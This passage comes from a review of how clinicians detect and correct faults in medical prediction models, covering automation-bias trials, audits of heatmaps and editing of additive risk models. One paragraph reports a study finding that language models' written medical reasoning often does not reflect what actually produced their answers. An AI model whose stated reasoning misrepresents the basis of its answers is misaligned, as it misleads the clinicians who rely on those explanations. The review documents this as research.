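Participants received no explanations and never saw the same call with a different race, so they could have detected the model's use of race only by finding a pattern across eight different emergencies. Someone investigating the model could have changed the race in a summary and seen the recommendation change.

### Using a model and auditing it

A clinician using a model wants to know what is wrong with a particular patient, while an auditor wants to know what the model relies on. Auditors can look at many cases, choose those most likely to expose a fault, and alter an input to see whether the prediction changes. Jabbour, Nagendran, Adam and their colleagues all put clinicians in the position of users, so their experiments measure whether someone occupied with a patient happens to notice a fault in the tool. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that their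 participants were making treatment decisions and that other clinicians might understand the explanations better.

The distinction matters most when a model is right for the wrong reasons, because an auditor who accepts its answer misses the fault, even though a user who accepts it treats the patient correctly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that includes such cases, in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

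Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's, or its first choice when it listed five:

| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
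| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. Radiologists did catch more errors with it than with the list of five, which seems to have drawn them towards the model's first choice. But they accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw little or no explanation. Some of their advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. It was not significant among the cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, although excluding the other cases made a difference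 less likely to appear.

When the model's diagnosis was right, errors in its step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the radiologists' agreement with it. They agreed in 94.0% of assessments when the reasoning was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. Some may have noticed the errors and still agreed because the diagnosis was correct. The experiment recorded only the radiologists' diagnoses, so it could not distinguish those who noticed a wrong reason from those who missed it.

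### Experience, training and warnings

If incidental noticing depends on skill, more experienced clinicians should do better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The researchers invented suggestions and presented them as an AI's. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers accepted many suggestions that conflicted with the image in front of them.

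A study of radiography, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Participants first interpreted an image alone and then saw a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. Participants had already committed to an answer, which may have made them less likely to defer to the AI.

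General training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critically evaluating AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

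Blinded reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given flawed recommendations scored 14.0 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of their cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably larger than 14 points. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

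Telling physicians which recommendations to doubt works better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

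This is a gain in attention, and it depends on software first finding something suspicious. The inserted errors were also wrong recommendations, which another model can detect from the facts of the case. But models that had learned the same spurious correlation from similar data might all rate a wrong reason as sound.

### Experts as auditors

Some recent work asks experts to judge the explanation itself. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed 912 scans with heatmaps to judge whether the heatmaps marked real tumour areas, missed suspicious ones or highlighted irrelevant features. The heatmaps overlapped well with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists, and they missed a lesion or highlighted it too faintly in only three to five cases.

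This was set up like an audit, but the researchers had not planted a fault, so the results cannot show whether the radiologists would have found one. The radiologists also diagnosed each scan before and after seeing the heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Since the second reading was always the one with the heatmap, some of the gain may have come from seeing the scan again.

Radiologists can instead check the materials for an audit and let software detect wrong reasons. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real, normal X-ray. The researchers gave the original and altered images to existing diagnostic models and measured how the predicted probability of each disease changed. If adding one disease also raises the predicted probability of another that is absent from the image, the model may be treating the first as evidence of the second.

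That inference fails if the program has accidentally added both diseases. Radiologists therefore read the altered images, and the researchers removed those that looked unrealistic or contained certain unintended abnormalities. They also used the readings to establish how often the studied diseases really appeared together. The task suits radiologists because they judge what X-rays show every day and do not have to infer a model's reasoning from a heatmap.

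#### Reading a language model's reasoning

A language model's written reasoning looks easier to audit than a heatmap because a physician can object to a particular sentence. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), annotators checked the reasoning of 17 models for errors familiar from human diagnosis, such as settling on an answer too early. They found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations, with rates ranging from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. Ten of the 93 individual errors were of high severity. How many errors the annotators missed is unknown because nobody had inserted a known set.

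In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two physicians independently compared 12 pairs of reasoning texts. They looked for factual errors, potential harm and gaps, and could highlight passages that seemed biased. They described the texts from the baseline method as too long and repetitive, with more factual and logical errors. The comparison shows that physicians can make such annotations, but 12 pairs are too few to show much about how reliably they do so.

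Length itself makes reasoning harder to check. Participants who examined reasoning for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that it was long, repetitive and badly structured. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or followed several branches. Some checked the initial plan, some checked the main assumptions, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. Several used web searches or their own knowledge to verify a step.

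Even a careful check of a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced the answer, because the answer may not depend on that reasoning. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* with 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. They edited the questions and the reasoning in clinically important ways, such as reversing the severity of a symptom, changing a finding from present to absent, or removing evidence. After 72.9% of the destructive edits, the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Accuracy also stayed the same when they corrupted the reasoning and when they did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

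Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not always a mistake. The unchanged reasoning is harder to justify, because a physician reading it would not learn that the model had ignored a reversed finding. The result for corrupted reasoning matters more for correcting a model, because an expert could fix a faulty step without affecting the answer.

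## Cases of clinicians editing additive risk models

In an additive model, unlike a language model, correcting the explanation also corrects the prediction. The model calculates a patient's risk by adding up scores from separate curves, and clinicians see those same curves as the explanation. When they edit a curve, every prediction that uses it changes.

### Reading and changing a risk function

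For a patient with feature values x₁ to x_k, an additive model of a yes-or-no outcome computes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k).

P is the predicted probability of the outcome, such as death, and β₀ is a baseline score. Each f is a *risk function*, a curve that gives a score for every value of one feature. The left side is the log-odds of the outcome. Models add scores on this scale because adding probabilities could give a total above 1. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Some models also contain functions of two features, such as age and cancer. These functions appear as heatmaps.

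The death rate of about 11% in the pneumonia records corresponds to a baseline of −2.1. In one version of the pneumonia model, asthma has a score of −0.2. If a patient's other scores add up to zero, asthma lowers the total to −2.3 and the predicted risk to 9.1%. Setting the asthma score to zero brings the prediction back to 10.9%. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so removing a whole curve does not make the model's predictions too high or too low overall.

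The clinicians in the cases below worked with *explainable boosting machines*, additive models that learn each curve from many small decision trees. Each curve looks like a staircase because the model divides a feature into narrow ranges, called bins, and gives each bin one score. The software also trains the model on several random samples of the data and shows how much each curve varies from sample to sample.

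To read a curve correctly, clinicians need to know how many patients each part of it is based on. In the pneumonia model, risk appears to drop after the age of 100, but very few patients were that old, and the curve varies enough between samples that the true one could be flat. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate is 0, which stood for "normal or not measured". No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so that part of the heart-rate curve is not based on any patients.

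A clinician who objects to part of a curve can flatten it by giving several bins the same score, or smooth it by drawing a straight line between two points. A gentler method, isotonic regression, finds the closest curve that never falls. If three neighbouring bins with equal numbers of patients have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it changes them to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The clinician can also remove a curve by setting all its scores to zero.

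### Deleting a term without retraining

Deleting a curve from a finished model and retraining the model without that feature can have very different effects. Suppose that asthma lowers the score by 0.2 and wheezing has no effect of its own, but half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with a tenth of the others. Deleting the asthma curve after training raises the asthmatics' scores and leaves the wheezing curve at zero. If researchers instead drop asthma from the data and retrain, the model can use wheezing as a partial substitute. The score for wheezing then falls by about

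0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.08

relative to not wheezing. Patients who wheeze for other reasons now look safer too, and the error is harder to find because the model no longer contains a curve for asthma.

For this reason, Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises keeping suspect features in the data during training, letting the model become as biased as it can, and only then editing or deleting their curves. *What the FAQ*, part of the documentation for the widely used software package InterpretML, similarly recommends waiting until after training to constrain curves that should only rise or only fall, because a model trained under that constraint may compensate through correlated features.

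Deleting a curve removes only what the model stored in it. Training may have split the asthma pattern between the curves for asthma and chronic lung disease, which also lowers the predicted risk in the pneumonia model. A clinician who deletes only one of these curves leaves part of the fault in place, like the radiologist who marks the hospital tag but not the dark border.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, propose a different way to edit, using software that approximates the set of all additive models whose error on the training data stays below a chosen limit. When a user changes a curve, the software checks whether the edited model is still in the set and, if not, can replace it with a nearby model that is. Users can also sample many models from the set to see whether a sudden jump in a curve appears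 in most of them or only in the first one they looked at.

This works well for removing noise without losing accuracy, but less well for correcting wrong reasons. The limit on training error keeps the model close to the data that produced them, and other curves may shift to compensate for the edit. Sampling has a similar weakness, because the asthma pattern could appear in every accurate model and still be a wrong reason.

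Researchers outside medicine also edit curves after training. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes editing the curves of features whose physical effects are well understood, in a model that predicts how far ground slides sideways in an earthquake. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes edits to a model that finds certain storm clouds in satellite images.

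### GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit the curves of additive models with a mouse in a web browser, which used to require programming. The team included two physicians. A user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line through it, make it rise or fall steadily, align it with a neighbouring bin, or delete its effect.

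Three panels beside the curve are meant to prevent careless edits:

- The metric panel recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit. Users can view it for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women.
- The feature panel compares the affected patients with the whole training set and lists the features on which they differ most.
- The history panel stores every edit with a time and a note explaining it. Users can return to any earlier version, and they must review and confirm all edits before saving the model.

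#### Pneumonia edits

Wang and colleagues used the tool on the pneumonia data. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call, after discussing them with a physician and two other researchers. The predicted probability of death rose abruptly by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The group feared that patients aged 81 to 86 might not get the care they needed because their scores were comparatively low, so they replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line.

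They also raised the scores of patients over 100 to match those of slightly younger patients. The model had rated them about as safe as people 30 years younger. This edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the metric panel's sample. The edited model wrongly predicted death for two more of them, so overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The feature panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. Finally, the group set the score for asthma to zero. They called this conservative, since asthmatics might need an above-average score.

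Wang and colleagues acknowledge that editing a few bins barely changes overall accuracy. A small drop is also hard to interpret, because such edits are meant to depart from the data. Clinicians can use the panel to catch an accidental change that ruins the model, but not to confirm that a deliberate change was right.

The session is also weak evidence that a physician would find these faults. *GAM Changer*, an earlier paper on the prototype by Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), had already described the same three edits as a hypothetical example, and Caruana and colleagues had discussed the odd parts of the age curve in 2015.

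#### Sepsis edits

In a second case, a physician on the team trained a model on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician made all the edits after discussing them with three other researchers.

Risk dipped slightly for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine helped, delaying sepsis treatment beyond the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. The physician also smoothed out several smaller dips at higher temperatures, which had no physiological explanation, commenting that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer".

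Choosing the tool also required medical knowledge. The curve for breathing rate fluctuated at high rates, and a straight line would have removed the fluctuations. It would also have removed a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths per minute above normal. Rates in this range are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who are unlikely to need sepsis treatment. The physician therefore used isotonic regression, which kept the plateau.

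Some edits reflected a preference for one kind of error over another. The model's predicted risk fell again at the lowest blood pressures, where most of the readings were probably mistakes. The physician raised the scores there, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases of sepsis. For the same reason, the physician kept an unexplained rise in risk at very high pressures. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Two clinicians who agree about the medicine could therefore produce different models if they weigh these errors differently.

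Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital and monitor it there. Until someone does, the case shows how a physician reasons about curves but not whether patients benefit.

#### The user evaluation

Seven data scientists evaluated GAM Changer in sessions of about an hour. All already built additive models at work and had volunteered through the online forum of a software library for such models. Two worked in healthcare, but the test model predicted whether loan applicants would repay, a task the researchers chose because it required no specialised knowledge. On seven-point scales, the participants' average ratings were 6.14 for ease of use, 5.86 for ease of understanding and 7.00 for enjoyment.

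These ratings cannot show whether clinicians would edit a medical model well. The researchers also gave participants a list of suggested edits, so participants did not have to find the faults themselves.

Participants' responses to one suggested edit to the loan model were more informative. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with slightly more debt. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because other features already covered credit experience and the other because they did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the pattern, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts before changing it. One participant worried about misuse of the tool: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship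 they want."

### Inspecting a whole model in Münster

The GAM Changer cases describe edits to a few chosen curves. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had a team inspect every curve of a model and recorded what happened. They used 15,589 intensive-care stays at the University Hospital Münster in Germany between 2006 and 2019. The model predicts whether a patient discharged to an ordinary ward will return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days. One of these outcomes followed 5.7% of the stays.

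The hospital's data yielded 1,423 features, far too many for people to check one by one. An automatic procedure selected 80 functions of one feature and then added five functions of two features. Two senior physicians, one from the intensive-care units and one responsible for the department's data infrastructure, inspected these 85 functions with the model's developer. The inspection took 4 hours, or about 3 minutes per function.

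Before they started, they agreed on four problems that could justify removing a function. They found at least one of these in 33 functions and removed 18:

| Problem | Functions affected | Removed for this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces an unfair disparity in care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an artefact in the data | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

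Some functions had several problems, so the columns add up to more than 33 and 18. The absence of disparities is weak evidence that the model was fair, because none of the 85 functions used the patient's sex.

#### The clotting test

The most useful discovery concerned partial thromboplastin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. The model assigned a lower risk to patients whose highest value in the last three days before discharge was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. From histograms of patients' values, the team recognised that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The lower risk in this range was an artefact of the old procedure for heart-surgery patients and would not apply to future patients, so the team removed all five functions based on this test.

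An expert in blood clotting could still miss this problem, because it came from how one hospital had measured clotting. According to Hegselmann and colleagues, no one had raised it before the inspection.

Other decisions were less clear. One curve assigned a higher risk to a narrow range of haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) than to values just above and below it. The team thought this contradicted medical knowledge, since risk should rise as haematocrit falls. The paper describes the curve as removed, but its list of all 85 functions marks it as kept. The team also kept the age curve, despite a peak at 60 that had no obvious explanation.

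#### What inspection did to accuracy

Hegselmann and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which summarises how many of the patients a model flags really have the outcome. On this measure, random guessing would score about the same as the outcome's frequency, here roughly 0.06. They also used the ordinary AUC. The ± values show how much the results varied across five splits of the data.

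| Model | PR-AUC | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 one-feature functions | 0.151 ± 0.028 | 0.652 ± 0.034 |
| Best 80 one-feature functions | 0.130 ± 0.021 | 0.681 ± 0.026 |
| The 85 inspected functions | 0.113 ± 0.018 | 0.646 ± 0.010 |
| The 67 functions left after inspection | 0.119 ± 0.020 | 0.680 ± 0.025 |

The final model has a higher PR-AUC and AUC than the model using all 85 functions that the team inspected, and Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that inspection improved generalisation. Its PR-AUC is lower than that of the model using the best 80 functions, and its AUC is practically the same. Compared with the model using all 1,423 functions, its PR-AUC is 0.032 lower and its AUC is 0.028 higher.

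The edited model probably outperformed the 85-function model because the team removed the five two-feature functions. Adding them had lowered the PR-AUC from 0.130 to 0.113 and the AUC from 0.681 to 0.646. The training method fits one-feature functions first and adds the others afterwards, so deleting those five should restore roughly the 80-function model. The team also removed 13 one-feature functions, which appears to have lowered the PR-AUC by about 0.011 relative to the 80-function model. A developer who compared the 80- and 85-function models on held-out data would also have dropped the two-feature functions, without any clinicians. All these differences are small relative to the variation between splits, so inspection may have had no real effect on accuracy.

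Removing the clotting functions should improve predictions for patients treated after the change in 2019, while removing a valid but uninterpretable function should make predictions worse. The team removed both kinds, so the totals combine the two effects, and a small loss would not mean that the clinicians were wrong.

After inspection, the model performed about as well as gradient boosting, a less readable method that used all 1,423 features and reached a PR-AUC of 0.123 and an AUC of 0.665. The inspected model did better than logistic regression (0.092 and 0.587). It also performed about as well as gradient boosting on records from an American hospital. Because Hegselmann and colleagues retrained both models on those records, this comparison supports the type of model and the choice of features but does not test whether the curves approved in Münster work elsewhere.

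#### The team's doubts

Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledged that the judgements were hard. Most functions had at least a trace of one of the four problems, so the team removed only those with a clear problem that affected many patients. They considered this rule vague and expected low agreement if other people repeated the inspection. The three inspectors decided jointly, so the study did not measure agreement.

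The team also noticed that its members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence. A clinician can think of a plausible medical explanation for almost any bump, and may then approve a curve that reflects only noise. When the team understood a function less well, they tended to trust more that the model had found something useful, and they found it harder to justify removing the function.

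Part of the difficulty is that clinicians usually combine many measurements over a patient's whole history, whereas a risk function isolates one measurement in a fixed period before discharge. The team had particular trouble with trends, measures of spread and pairs of features that doctors do not normally consider together. They suggested letting clinicians choose understandable features before training.

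Reading the graphs was probably not the doctors' main obstacle. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) had found in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* that doctors can interpret risk functions correctly and feel confident doing so, although complex curves are harder. In the later inspection, the team could often describe a curve accurately but still not know whether it belonged in the model.

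### Odd curves that record treatment

Clinicians may call a curve implausible because it contradicts physiology, when it accurately records what happened to treated patients. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, studied how this happens when doctors start treatment at a memorable number. If t(x) is the share of patients with test result x who receive treatment, the observed risk is

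(1 − t(x)) · untreated risk + t(x) · treated risk.

Suppose untreated risk rises steadily with x and reaches 20% at the threshold, where treatment lowers it to 12%. If doctors treat everyone above the threshold and nobody below it, the observed risk drops suddenly from 20% to 12%. If they follow the threshold loosely, t(x) rises gradually and the curve has a rounded peak instead. In both cases, the sickest patients can appear safer than moderately sick ones.

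Lengerich and colleagues looked for such jumps and peaks in the pneumonia records and in three datasets covering three decades of intensive care at one American hospital. They found one such peak for creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In the newest dataset, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher ones. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

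Sodium shows a similar pattern. In all three datasets, risk rose as sodium increased above the healthy range but started to fall at 150 mEq/L, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The fall coincided with greater use of water and electrolyte replacement.

A clinician editing the creatinine curve for a triage tool would have good reason to remove the fall. Otherwise the tool could give low priority to patients who survive only because they receive intensive treatment. But the fall also suggests that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from treatment that doctors now reserve for sicker ones. Removing it hides that evidence and makes the model worse at predicting deaths under current care, and a hospital may want those predictions for planning.

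Smoothing doesn't recover the untreated risk either. If an editor extends the peak as a flat line, patients with very high creatinine receive the same score as those at the peak, although without treatment they would probably be at greater risk. Some patients at the peak were treated too, so even that score may be too low. As with asthma, the clinician knows which way to correct the score but not by how much.

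The jump that Wang and colleagues smoothed in the pneumonia model may also reflect medical practice. Caruana and colleagues had suggested that doctors might, consciously or not, treat patients over 85 differently in a way that raised their risk of death. They also considered that the jump might be an artefact of the model. If differences in treatment explain the jump, the straight line between 81 and 87 hides a possible failure of care and makes patients just below 87 look sicker than they were.

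Changes over time can help to identify such effects. In the oldest intensive-care dataset, risk jumped at ages 50, 55, 60 and 80. The first three jumps became smoother in later data, but the jump at 80 remained. Ageing itself is unlikely to have changed this way in three decades, so medical practice is a more plausible cause. Caruana's rule of thumb is that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. By that rule, the unexplained peak at 60 in the Münster model deserved a closer look before anyone kept or smoothed it.

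Lengerich and colleagues' best check is to plot how often patients received a treatment against the same test result, as they did for creatinine and sodium. This requires treatment records, and a match between the treatment and risk curves is still only a correlation. The researchers say prospective studies would have to establish whether the thresholds cause the patterns. Some jumps may also come from sparse data. Until the cause is known, an editor can keep the original curve alongside the edited one, which GAM Changer's history makes easy.

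## Cases of clinicians rating a model's rules

The members of the Münster team saw each curve before judging it and noticed that they tended to invent explanations for it. Expert-augmented machine learning avoids this by hiding the model's answer. Clinicians read a description of a group of patients and estimate how the group's risk compares with the average. The researchers then compare these estimates with the recorded outcomes and weaken the parts of the model where the two differ most.

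### From trees to a disagreement score

The descriptions come from RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). RuleFit usually starts with gradient boosting, which trains many small decision trees in sequence so that each reduces the errors of those before it. A path through a tree is a chain of conditions, so the software can rewrite it as an if-then rule. One rule might cover patients over 75 with a systolic blood pressure below 80 and a score below 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where low scores mean poor responsiveness. The rule equals 1 for patients who meet all the conditions and 0 for all others.

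RuleFit then fits a regression on the rules,

score = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c_K r_K,

where r is the value of a rule and c its weight. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, called the lasso, sets most of them to exactly zero. Typically only about a tenth of the rules remain. On 100 artificial datasets, Friedman and Popescu found such models about as accurate as the best tree-based ones.

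Experts rate only the remaining rules. For each rule, a survey shows the typical values and ranges in the subgroup next to those of all patients, and the expert rates the subgroup's chance of the outcome on a five-point scale. The researchers then rank the rules twice, once by the average rating and once by how often the outcome occurred in each subgroup. The disagreement score is

(model rank − expert rank) / standard deviation of the expert ratings.

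Dividing by the standard deviation gives a disagreement more weight when the experts agree among themselves. In the study of children on ventilators by Digitale and colleagues, the most disputed rule had a model rank of 1, the lowest chance of success among the 46 rules. Its expert rank was 43 and the standard deviation was 0.65, so the score is

(1 − 43) / 0.65 ≈ −65.

Another rule had ranks of 22 and 13, a gap of only nine places, but scored 31 because the experts agreed so closely (0.29). A third had a gap of 22 places but scored only −21 because their ratings varied much more (1.06).

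Finally, the researchers fit the weights again. The "hard" version of the method drops the most disputed rules. The "soft" version keeps every rule but penalises a rule's weight more heavily the larger the absolute value of its score. In both versions, as with a mask, experts can make the model rely less on a rule but cannot specify its weight.

### Two faults in a widely used dataset

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, using records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from the public MIMIC dataset. RuleFit produced 126 rules for predicting death in hospital from 17 variables, and 15 clinicians in San Francisco rated them all. In general, patients in the groups the clinicians considered riskier did die more often. The researchers then examined the 12 rules for which the clinicians' ratings differed most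 from the actual death rates.

Some of these rules exposed a miscoded variable. Clinicians expected patients with very low coma scores to be at high risk, but the records showed a lower risk. Staff cannot assess the responsiveness of a patient with a breathing tube, and MIMIC gave all such patients the lowest score. Among patients with scores below 8, 19% of those with a tube died, compared with 28% of those without one. The group with tubes was about five times as large. The dataset's curators confirmed the coding, which researchers had largely ignored.

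Other rules exposed a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affected both a variable and the outcome. Clinicians rated patients with a high oxygen ratio, which compares oxygen in the blood with oxygen in the air the patient breathes, as low risk. More of these patients died than the clinicians expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of all patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Almost none of the patients with missing values had a breathing tube, whereas 60% of those with measurements had one. A rule that required a ratio above 337 therefore excluded everyone with a filled-in value and selected mostly patients with tubes. Above that threshold, 13% of patients with tubes died, compared with 4.6% of the others.

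The clinicians had judged the oxygen ratio by its physiological meaning, while the model had used it to detect a breathing tube. A list of important features would not have revealed this difference, because the ratio was the most important variable for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings.

In other cases the clinicians were probably wrong. Gennatas and colleagues found that the clinicians overestimated the risk for patients around 80 who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin levels, which earlier research had linked to death. The disagreement score is no help in telling these errors from faults in the data. For example, one of the rules about older patients had a gap of 48 places, and a rule affected by the miscoding had a gap of 43.

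Finding the miscoding was probably more useful than penalising the rules, because researchers who know about it can add a variable for breathing tubes and retrain the model. This addresses the problem wherever coma scores appear, while dropping a few disputed rules leaves the faulty scores in the others.

#### Accuracy after the data changed

On held-out patients from the same data, dropping disputed rules lowered accuracy, because RuleFit had selected rules that fit those data. Gennatas and colleagues also tested the models on a newer release of MIMIC. It included the same patients, with some values changed because the curators had rebuilt the database, as well as new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. For both groups, dropping the most disputed rules improved accuracy, but keeping only the 53 least disputed ones lowered it. Models without the more disputed rules also needed only about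 400 training patients to reach their best accuracy, compared with 800 for models with all the rules. These advantages disappeared when the researchers trained and tested on the newer release.

Accuracy on data from the same source is a poor guide to how heavy the penalty should be, as with Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients. With enough patients from that source, a penalty of zero would give the highest accuracy. Gennatas and colleagues therefore call for a separate validation set, ideally from another institution, which they did not have.

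### Taking children off ventilators

Digitale and colleagues had data from a second hospital, although it belonged to the same academic health system and used the same record software. Their model predicts whether a child will successfully come off a ventilator 12 hours later. The 25 raters included nurses and respiratory therapists as well as physicians, and their average ratings broadly agreed with the records (R² = 0.66). The table shows the AUC of the original model and of five of the seven versions that used the ratings:

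| Model | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original RuleFit model | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

No version improved on the original model at the first hospital. At the second, dropping three rules raised the AUC by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013). Digitale and colleagues consider this gain unlikely to matter clinically, presumably because the two hospitals' patients were not very different. The 0.007 figure may be slightly too high, because without a third dataset they had to choose the best version and test it on the same patients.

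Most of the gain came from dropping the most disputed rule. It covered children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours, were slightly less sedated than average, and had no recent note of ineligibility for a trial of breathing on their own. In the training data, none of them successfully came off the ventilator 12 hours later, but the experts rated their chances as somewhat or much better than average.

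Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts were wrong about this rule. The 12 hours meant only that the child was on a ventilator at that point, and most children needed several days. The experts may have taken it to mean that the child was ready to come off the ventilator after 12 hours, which would probably indicate healthy lungs and good prospects. Two other rules among the most disputed concerned very long periods on a ventilator, so the experts may have given too much weight to time in general.

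Even so, the rule was unreliable. The success rate in this group was 0 in the training data, but 0.2 among the first hospital's test patients and 0.4 at the second hospital. Dropping the rule could therefore help even if the experts had misread it. A developer might have noticed the change by checking each rule on held-out patients, without asking any clinicians.

The experts' ratings may not explain the whole gain. After dropping rules, Digitale and colleagues switched to a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, to fit the remaining weights. This change alone could have affected the AUC slightly. Dropping random rules and refitting in the same way would test for this, much as Shrestha and colleagues used wrong masks as a control in visual question answering.

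### An early-warning system in Guangzhou

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let experts rewrite rules as well as reject them. Their system warns intensive-care staff that a patient's blood pressure or blood oxygen may become dangerously low within three hours. They trained it on four vital signs recorded every second from patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. The team included employees of Mindray, which makes the monitors that recorded the data.

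A random forest, a model made of many separately trained trees, yielded 3,198 rules, and the lasso reduced them to 389. Three clinicians then scored each rule's plausibility from 1 to 3. The researchers dropped rules that both scored 1 and ranked in the least accurate third, leaving 180. That criterion cannot account for all 209 removals, because a third of 389 is about 130. They also excluded rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell, which may account for the rest.

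Next, 15 clinicians reviewed the patients for whom each rule had raised an alert. They changed or added conditions and settled conflicts by majority vote, and the software adjusted the thresholds. The finished rules have about nine conditions each. To make alerts readable, the system sorts the rules into nine patterns, such as a rising heart rate with falling blood pressure, and displays the pattern beside the patient's vital signs.

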